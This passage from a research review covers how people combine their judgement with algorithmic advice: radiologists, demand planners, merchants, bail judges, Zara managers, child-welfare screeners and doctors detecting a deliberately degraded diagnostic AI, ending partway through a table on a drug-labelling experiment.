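Professionals with years of training have similar difficulties. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. They always saw the X-ray, and in some rounds they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that used only the X-ray, so the history gave the radiologists information the AI didn't have. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference diagnoses.

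The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them. In practice, showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but showing them the clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

The AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and its own by 18%, and in a survey only 16% of participants thought it was inaccurate. Gains and losses in performance cancelled out on average. Radiologists improved when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. The AI helped those who had been unsure and harmed the performance of those who had been confident, correctly or not, that nothing was wrong. 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI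 than without it.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared readings of the same patient by the same radiologist with and without the AI, and fitted this equation:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds from own reading

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's prediction points to an abnormality. An ideal reader who took account of any overlap between the two sources would have *b* = *d* = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. (These are weights on log odds, which differ from the weight of advice.)

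Radiologists' assessments sometimes got worse when they saw the AI's prediction. Giving the prediction too little weight can't explain this, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still improves. Agarwal and colleagues' equation for how radiologists combine the prediction with their own reading fitted best when it included a second mistake, in which radiologists treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image.

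This can mislead radiologists. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain abnormality, a radiologist puts one patient's risk at 10%, and the AI puts it at 40%. Because 40% is above the base rate, the AI's figure looks like evidence of the abnormality, and with the estimated weights the radiologist would go from 10% to about 16%. The correct response depends on how the AI usually scores patients whom this radiologist rates at 10%. If the healthy patients in that group are more likely than the sick ones to score 40%, the radiologist should lower the estimate. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while an ideal reader would have lowered them.

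*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats this neglect of correlation as part of a general theory of when AI advice impairs decisions. The error resembles counting a clinical sign twice, but here the evidence counted twice is a shadow on an X-ray that neither the clinician nor the model has described in words.

These effects may be larger or smaller in current practice. The radiologists read old cases, had only brief training with the tool, and used a classifier that newer systems have surpassed. The average opinion of five experts is an imperfect reference, although the results held when the reference was set in several other ways. Paying the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that lack of effort explains the results.

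In related work on fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. If that is typical, showing operators how often they themselves are wrong will correct this under-response more than telling them how good the model is.

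### What demand planners' adjustments achieve

Companies that forecast sales have recorded this kind of judgement for decades. Software produces a forecast for each product, and planners then adjust it, supposedly to allow for events such as promotions. According to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an early account of several companies, planners adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average. A food manufacturer's staff changed 91%, while four forecasters at a retailer changed only about 8%, probably because they had more than 26,000 to get through each week. The practice takes a lot of time, and a pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month.

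*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the four, planners' adjustments to the model's forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Planners usually need a reason, such as a lost customer, to change a forecast by a third, but a 2% change may be little more than a hunch. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

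*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a common analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, with some variation between the datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward adjustments, particularly large ones, typically improved it.

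Optimism is one explanation for the difference between the two directions. Another is that planners sometimes raise a forecast because running out of stock would cost more than having some left over. That may be good for the business even though it counts as a forecasting error, but it would be clearer to keep the forecast as the best estimate of demand and add the safety stock separately.

Planners are supposed to adjust forecasts because they know things the software doesn't. In the 2025 analysis, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners used such information effectively. They appeared to react to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value. Statistically correcting their adjustments for their usual biases improved the forecasts. For example, if a planner's upward changes are typically twice as large as they should be, a company can halve them and keep whatever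 information they contain.

### When adjustments raise profits

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, describes a field experiment that measured profit as well as accuracy at a chain selling spare parts. An algorithm used a demand forecast to decide how much stock to hold. For some products the company left the forecast unchanged, and for others it let its merchants adjust the forecast first. Letting merchants make changes raised profits by 4.92% on average.

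The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants' changes to the forecast helped the 30% of products that had earned the highest gross margin in the previous year, hurt those between the 10th and 40th percentiles, and had no clear effect on the rest. Among established products, the merchants changed the forecast for 79% of those in the less profitable half, nearly as often as in the more profitable half (82%). By the appendix's figures, allowing changes only to the top 30% would have produced about 7% more benefit than allowing them everywhere, and would have spared the merchants most of the work.

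The appendix also gives a condition for when an adjustment reduces the variance of a forecast's errors. If ε is the model's error and η is the adjustment, then it helps when:

Cov(ε, η) < −½ Var(η)

Adjustments improve forecasts only if they counter the model's errors strongly enough to make up for the noise they add. In a single case, an adjustment helps if it moves the forecast in the right direction by less than twice the error. If a forecast is 10 units too high, cutting it by 10 removes the error, but cutting it by 20 leaves an equally large error in the other direction. The merchants' adjustments easily made up for their noise. They added 2,361 units of variance, but their covariance with the model's errors, which counts twice in the total, was −2,065, so the total variance fell by 1,768.

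Merchants' changes helped most for products whose sales were growing, where past data are a poor guide. The changes cut the mean squared error for these products from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. However, only 521 of the products were growing, and the estimates for them are less precise.

Human judgement did better here than in the demand-planning record, but the two sets of results are compatible. The average gain came mostly from a minority of products that were worth a merchant's attention. An experiment at one chain can't show whether merchants elsewhere would do as well, or whether they would have added as much to a better forecast.

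### What experience does to the use of advice

Experience should help people recognise a model's mistakes, but it can also make them slower to accept that the model is right. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied both effects among 153 IT support staff at a large Indian technology company. The staff resolved requests for technical help, such as password resets, both by hand and with a tool that suggested solutions and carried out the one they selected. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the staff this.

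Overall, they resolved 70% of requests with the tool and 68% by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results varied sharply with experience. The table shows how the tool changed the share of requests resolved, first for all requests, then only for those a participant had not already seen in the other format.

| IT experience | All requests | First-time requests only |
|---|---|---|
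| Up to 3 years | −21 points | −29 points |
| Over 3 and up to 6 years | +16 points | −1 point (not significant) |
| Over 6 and up to 9 years | +20 points | +21 points |
| Over 9 years | −5 points (not significant) | +5 points (not significant) |

People with a moderate amount of experience gained the most from the tool, but only those with six to nine years' experience gained in both comparisons. The least experienced people did worse with the tool than without it, which surprised Allen and Choudhury.

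Both the newest and the most senior staff often set requests aside even when the tool had suggested the right solution. The newest staff tended to set aside difficult requests, and told interviewers they couldn't tell whether the suggestion was right. The senior staff set aside requests that were no harder than those they attempted. They said they would be responsible if an automated fix brought down an important server, and they were reluctant to run one without seeing its steps. Allen and Choudhury describe this behavior as aversion, but some of it may be reasonable caution, because the experiment counted resolved requests and not the damage from a rare disaster.

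In experiments by Logg and colleagues, professionals who worked on national security for the US government heavily discounted advice from both algorithms and people when making forecasts, which made their forecasts less accurate. They had less reason to trust their own experience than IT workers, who usually find out the same day whether a fix has worked. Geopolitical forecasting gives slow and ambiguous feedback, so years of practice may raise confidence more than skill.

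### Weather forecasters and forecasting contests

Weather forecasters get unusually fast and clear feedback, and for a long time they improved on their models. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak et al., 2014) found that US government forecasters predicting heavy rain a day ahead beat the main American models by 20% to 40% and the leading European model by 5% to 15%. When forecasters made large changes to temperature forecasts, the changes generally helped, much as in demand planning. But the forecasters did not beat the best guidance that combined many model runs and corrected them for known biases.

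Forecasters achieved those margins over conventional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, an AI model that learns from past weather, was more accurate than the leading conventional model on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. A forecaster's advantage over conventional models is therefore weak evidence of how much the same forecaster would add to an AI model.

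AI has gained on people even faster in forecasting contests about politics, economics and other current events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points. AFP reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that in September 2026 AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

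These contests score people and machines separately, so they don't show how well the two would do together. If their errors were equally large and independent, the best weight on each would be 0.5, which would cut the typical error by 29%. A professional who gave the AI a weight of 0.3 would still cut it by 24%. But if the AI's errors then fell to half the size of the professional's, keeping that weight would produce larger errors than using the AI alone.

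## Do people's overrides improve the results?

Many laboratory experiments have compared people who do a task with a model's advice to people working alone and, less often, to the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reached the same conclusion from 1,955 results in 420 papers, nearly all of them new and all about generative AI, which produces content such as text and images.

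### What the pooled experiments show

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues use a statistic called Hedges' g:

g = *c* × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The factor *c* is slightly below 1 and corrects for a bias in small samples. Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If *g* is 0.53, people working with AI average about 75. A negative *g* would mean that the people working with AI did worse.

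| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Results behind the last figure | 370, from 106 experiments | 171, from 54 experiments |

The last comparison requires a test of the AI alone, and only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis included one. Researchers who run that test may choose tasks that an AI can easily do alone, so the figure of −0.35 may not apply to the other experiments. Eight of the 54 had unusual results, and without them the loss shrinks to −0.20. The comparison also slightly overstates the loss when a person and an AI perform about equally well, because the higher of their two scores is then partly luck. Although the loss is larger than in 2024,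 this doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the margins of error overlap and the AI systems were of different kinds.

In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. For images of birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Participants' overrides therefore removed a net 17 errors per 100 bird images but added a net four per 100 hotel reviews.

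Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That may be true, but some of the same pattern would appear without it, because someone who is right more often will also be right in more of their disagreements with a model, even if they choose those disagreements no better than anyone else.

Results also varied by type of task. Combining people and AI had a negative effect when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as most operators do. The effect was positive, but not clearly different from zero, when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI that explained its output, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in the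 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues examined each factor separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so they treat the results as ideas for new experiments.

AI agents carried out every stage of the 2026 analysis. They collected 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers, and then extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did an agent built on another company's model. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. But with a sample of only 30, up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain errors, and two AI models may misread the same table in the same way.

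The agents included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so the models in these experiments are older than those now in use. Gains over people working alone were also larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

### Bail judges

Court records of pretrial release decisions isolate overrides in a way that pooled averages don't, because they include both the algorithm's recommendation and the judge's decision. Judges also have much more at stake than most participants in experiments. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points system rated each defendant's risk and recommended detaining the 16% with the highest score for new arrests. Judges overrode 12%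 of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right. A detained defendant can't miss a court date and is very unlikely to be arrested for a new crime, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. Judges also differ in leniency, so a lenient judge who ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does will still override it, because the judge is willing to release defendants at a higher level of risk.

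Angelova and colleagues account for leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 83% of defendants, they estimate how much misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) there would have been if the court had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference in misconduct must then come from whom the judge chose to release.

That comparison still requires the misconduct rate that everyone in the low-scoring 83% would have if released, including those whom judges detained. The court assigned cases to the judges on each shift roughly at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rates they saw are close to the rate for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate for defendants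 below that score, fitted a line and used its value at 100% release. They repeated this for many scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at every release rate the judges used.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although this estimate has a wide margin of error.

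The averages show how experienced judges could do worse than chance. If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct. Among the defendants whom judges actually released, the figure was 15.9%, so the judges tended to detain people who were safer than average. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free to commit it.

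Most of the judges in this study did worse than the algorithm alone. Because all of them had seen the algorithm's recommendation, we can't tell from the results whether they would have done better or worse without it.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and luck is unlikely to be the main reason. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who were likely to be worse than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the rest and gave similar weight to the facts it used.

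The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered was useful, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise.

Most of this private information was in a short written report. Judges usually decided from the report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which do predict misconduct.

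The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. They released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants in the four shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases. The weaker judges' extra detentions did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate among those released.

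Experience, political affiliation and legal training did not predict which judges did well, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and ability to pay when setting bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. These comparisons involve few judges, and the better group probably includes some who were no more accurate than the algorithm. A court could use the results to choose what to teach its judges, but they are too uncertain to be used for deciding which judges may override the algorithm.

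### Recommendations and blame

A judge who overrides a recommendation may face more blame if the decision turns out badly. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a policy change in Kentucky that helps separate the effect of this potential blame from the effect of the prediction. Judges there already had access to each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

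Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% in borderline cases, compared with high-risk cases. The policy also required judges to consider the prediction, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had used the prediction in about 80% of cases before the change and, after allowing for this, attributes a rise of 30% to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, whose low risk must already have been obvious.

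Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it. The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure blame directly, and judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted. In either case, operators may follow advice without believing it, so a low override rate is poor evidence that they agree with it.

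The Kentucky effect was unusually large. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed AI tools in criminal courts and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Fear of blame doesn't always make judges cautious. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

### Overrides in retail

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested what happened when a car-parts retailer let its merchants override a data-driven stocking tool. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products, whose sales records probably contain most of what the merchants know.

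In the spare-parts experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, merchants also helped most with growing products but, unlike in the other experiment, their changes raised profits overall. They adjusted only the demand forecast, whereas merchants who override the stocking decision also replace the algorithm's calculation of how much to hold, and may do this less consistently than the algorithm does. This could explain the opposite results, although the products and tools may also have differed.

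The fashion chain Zara had trouble getting managers to use a tool that recommended weekly clearance prices to maximise revenue. In a 2008 pilot, the tool increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied how managers used it in the winter 2010 sales. Managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries. They often cut prices that the tool recommended leaving unchanged.

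Before Zara introduced the tool, managers cut prices whenever they expected stock to be left at the end of the sales, and many apparently kept doing so afterwards. The longer a product's stock was likely to last, the more often they overrode the recommended price and the further they moved from it. A shop can earn more by selling most of its stock at a higher price than by selling all of it cheaply. Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, so they had no financial reason to clear stock at the expense of revenue.

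Zara then added a measure of revenue to managers' screens. This had no clear effect, because the measure meant little to franchise managers without something to compare it with. A year later, the company also showed managers their own figure from the previous year, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in the other countries.

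Revenue also improved over these years, but Zara changed the screen for all managers at once, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca do not establish how much of the improvement came from fewer overrides. The pilot shows that the tool could beat the old way of setting prices, but not that every override lost money. Some managers may have known things about their local markets that the tool didn't take into account.

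### Staff who resisted wrong scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation, often noticed when a risk score was wrong. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be removed from home or that someone would report the family again. If the risk of removal was very high, the tool labelled the case mandatory, and a worker could skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

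A technical fault made some of the tool's database queries return zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and about 30% otherwise. They sent 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

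The investigations suggest that workers were right to worry about the underestimated cases. Among investigated calls with scores in the same range, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

This is good evidence that people can catch errors in a model's inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could see the correct records and had learned to assess calls before the tool existed. They ask whether workers trained after the tool was introduced would do as well. The findings are weaker evidence about cases where a model has the right data and still predicts poorly, because De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong when it differed from the one the model would have given with correct inputs. Workers corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high.

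College advisers get private information by talking to students. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, some students had specially trained advisers who met them often and used an early-warning system. After four years, these students' grades averaged 0.16 points higher than those of students with ordinary advising. The system could flag at-risk students, but advisers still had to work out what to do. For instance, one student had a medical condition that ruled out long walks, so the adviser drew up a timetable with classrooms close together.

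Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, tested whether advisers' actions reflected knowledge that an algorithm would lack. They adapted the test that Alur and colleagues had used on emergency doctors by pairing students with similar records and swapping the advisers' actions within each pair. Five of the 20 types of action passed, and these made up 67% of all actions advisers took.

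The 67% counts all actions that might reflect such knowledge, and the true share could be much lower. Three of the five types of action were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers used them for students who were already struggling. Schechtman and colleagues matched students mainly on data from when they enrolled, so an adviser who simply reacted to last term's grades could pass the test, even though an algorithm could use those grades too. None of these actions was strictly an override, because the advisers were adding to an alert, not rejecting a recommendation.

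### Why the results differ

| Setting | What operators knew that the model did not | Feedback on their decisions | What happened when they used their own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | A few facts in a written report | None about people they detained | About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
| Car parts, growing products | Probably something about new demand | Sales | Profitability rose |
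| Car parts, older products | Probably little | Sales | Profitability fell |
| Zara | Little sign of anything new | Sales and stock at first, revenue later | Managers kept to an old rule, with an unknown effect on revenue |
| Child welfare | The call and the correct records | Investigations of cases they sent on | Workers resisted many wrong scores |
| College advising | What students told them | Repeated meetings with the same students | Some actions may have reflected useful knowledge |

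People did best where they had relevant facts that the model lacked. That fits the broken-leg argument and explains why the same merchants could improve results for one product and worsen them for another. But access to such facts isn't enough. The bail judges all received the same kind of report, and only a few used it well.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. A bail judge who wrongly detains someone never finds out, and when a released defendant commits a serious crime, the new case usually goes to a different judge. An adviser at Georgia State met each student about ten times over four years and could see whether earlier advice had worked. Zara's managers had plenty of feedback, but at first it was mostly about stock, so it rewarded the wrong habit. But only the Zara study looked at a change in feedback, and adding the revenue measure alone had no clear effect on how often managers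 followed the tool. The settings also differ in many other ways.

Research on other professions is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. In another, most doctors' departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more about when an exception makes sense.

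Whether overrides help also depends on the quality of the model. The bail algorithm was a basic points system. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more accurate machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. When a model uses more of the record, operators also have less information that the model lacks.

### Overrides that serve other aims

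These results depend on what the researchers measured, and a judge who seems to predict badly may have another goal. This objection is weaker in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct in release decisions. Judges might still care more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis with violent crime alone and then with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. With the cost weights, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

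These checks can't rule out every other aim. For example, a judge might avoid detaining people with young children, and the study didn't measure that. That reason would not be lawful in this city, but it could still explain some of the overrides. At sentencing, judges may lawfully pursue several aims, so a similar gap between judges and an algorithm would be much weaker evidence of poor judgement.

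The objection is stronger in child welfare. The Allegheny tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, while the worker has to decide whether the family needs a visit now. An investigator may have seen the family recently, or the call may describe an immediate danger that has little to do with the family's history. The county did not expect workers to follow the score every time, and a worker could accept the prediction and still have good reason to override the score.

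Operators who override a model to serve an aim it leaves out can make their reason testable by stating the aim in advance. If a Zara manager cuts prices to make room for the next season's clothes, for example, the company can estimate what the space is worth and add that value to the tool's calculation. If the tool then recommends the same cuts, the manager was right about something the revenue figures didn't include. Otherwise, the manager needs another reason for the cuts.

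## Do people notice when a model is failing?

The hotline staff in Allegheny County did not follow many of the wrong scores, but they could check each score against the family's records. Operators have a harder task when a model starts to fail after months of working well and nothing on the screen shows it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated such a failure to see whether doctors would notice (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026).

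### The heart-sound experiment

The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors working under supervision and 11 more experienced doctors. They listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendation. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but had edited the recommendations so that the AI became less reliable after every ten recordings. For the last ten, the graph on the screen came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was wrong.

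Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first listened and gave their own answer, which they could revise after seeing the recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes operators think before they can accept advice. The first answers also showed how well these 24 participants did unaided.

| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
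|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 21–30 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58%, also worse than unaided |

Unaided accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings probably don't explain the decline. Participants did worse than the AI alone when it was reliable, and worse than they would have done without it when it was unreliable.

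All of the last ten recommendations were wrong, so 58% is also the share that participants overrode. Anyone who had realised that the AI was always wrong could have got all ten right by choosing the opposite answer. Participants who saw the advice first got 65% right, while those who gave their own answer first got 52%, about the same as chance. The spread of the scores implies a margin of error of about 14 points on that 13-point difference, so the experiment is better evidence that answering first did not help than that it did harm.

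Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse. Many participants had therefore overridden wrong recommendations without concluding that the system was failing.

A real failure could be harder to notice, because few systems fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a smaller or intermittent fault would leave fewer signs. But it could also be easier, because doctors can usually compare the advice with the patient in front of them and other test results. Schlicker and colleagues can't tell how much the mismatched graphs, rather than the wrong recommendations, affected the last block.

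### Why participants doubted themselves

Participants in the heart-sound experiment did not find out which answers were right. The main clue that the AI was failing was that it disagreed with them more often, but they could also take this as a sign that they were getting worse themselves.

The AI's stated accuracy made it reasonable for doctors to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. A doctor who is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time should expect the AI to be right in 86% of their disagreements, if their errors are independent. As the AI gets worse, disagreements become more frequent, and a doctor who still believes the 96% figure will conclude that most of them are their own mistakes.

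The confidence ratings fit this explanation. Doctors in the group that answered first became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues report that this drop in confidence was significant by the third block, while the drop in trust in the AI was not significant until the fourth. They tentatively suggest that the doctors questioned their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

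But the difference in timing is weak evidence. Trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and confidence after seeing the advice fell by almost the same amount, from 3.39 to 3.04. Trust ratings varied much more between participants, and the researchers collected only two per block, compared with ten confidence ratings. A fall in trust would therefore have taken longer to become statistically significant even if both had fallen at the same speed.

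### One wrong answer or a failing system

An operator can spot a wrong answer by comparing the recommendation with the evidence in that case, but detecting a decline in the system's performance requires comparing its recent record with its earlier one. An operator can be good at the first task and still fail at the second, as many participants in the heart-sound experiment did.

Operators who don't learn the right answers can still count how often they disagree with the model. The table shows how many disagreements to expect in ten cases for an operator who is right 80% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

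| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten cases |
|---|---|
| 96% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

An AI that was 96% accurate would disagree with this operator four or more times in about 17% of sets of ten cases, so a drop to 60% could easily be mistaken for bad luck at first. Eight disagreements would happen less than once in 5,000 sets, which would give an operator who kept count strong reason to suspect a problem. But the operator couldn't tell from the count whether they or the AI had changed unless someone established the right answers.

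When people do see the right answer after every case, they can follow a change in reliability, but slowly. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid and then estimated the chance that its next answer would be right. Their estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability after each change but lagged behind it. One of the models of learning that Strickland and colleagues compare is the delta rule:

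new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *a* sets how fast the person learns. If *a* is 0.1, a single error lowers the person's estimate of the aid's accuracy from 90% to 81%. If the aid's true accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, the estimate will still be about 64% on average after ten more cases. If *a* were 0.3, the person would notice the drop sooner, but one ordinary mistake would cut the estimate from 90% to 63%.

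Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, found no such adjustment. Their 80 participants judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, and learned the right answer each time. Over 300 images, the automated assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust did not follow accuracy in either group, and the group that started with the reliable assistant trusted it more throughout. The two studies may conflict because they asked different questions. People have to think about the recent record to estimate the chance that the next answer is right, but they can respond to "I can trust the automated system" from a general impression.

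People can also begin to adapt to a failing model without fully adapting. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of an AI's advice dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 of 30 problems. Participants chose good moves in 70% of the ten problems before the drop, 21% of the next five, and 33% of the last five. The answers they gave before seeing the advice showed no comparable fall. Only 8% of the participants Liu could assess individually got back to at least nine-tenths of their accuracy before the drop.

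### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A system can also be wrong from the start in a way that no single case reveals. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested 223 people who said they were doctors across two online experiments. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second.

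| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
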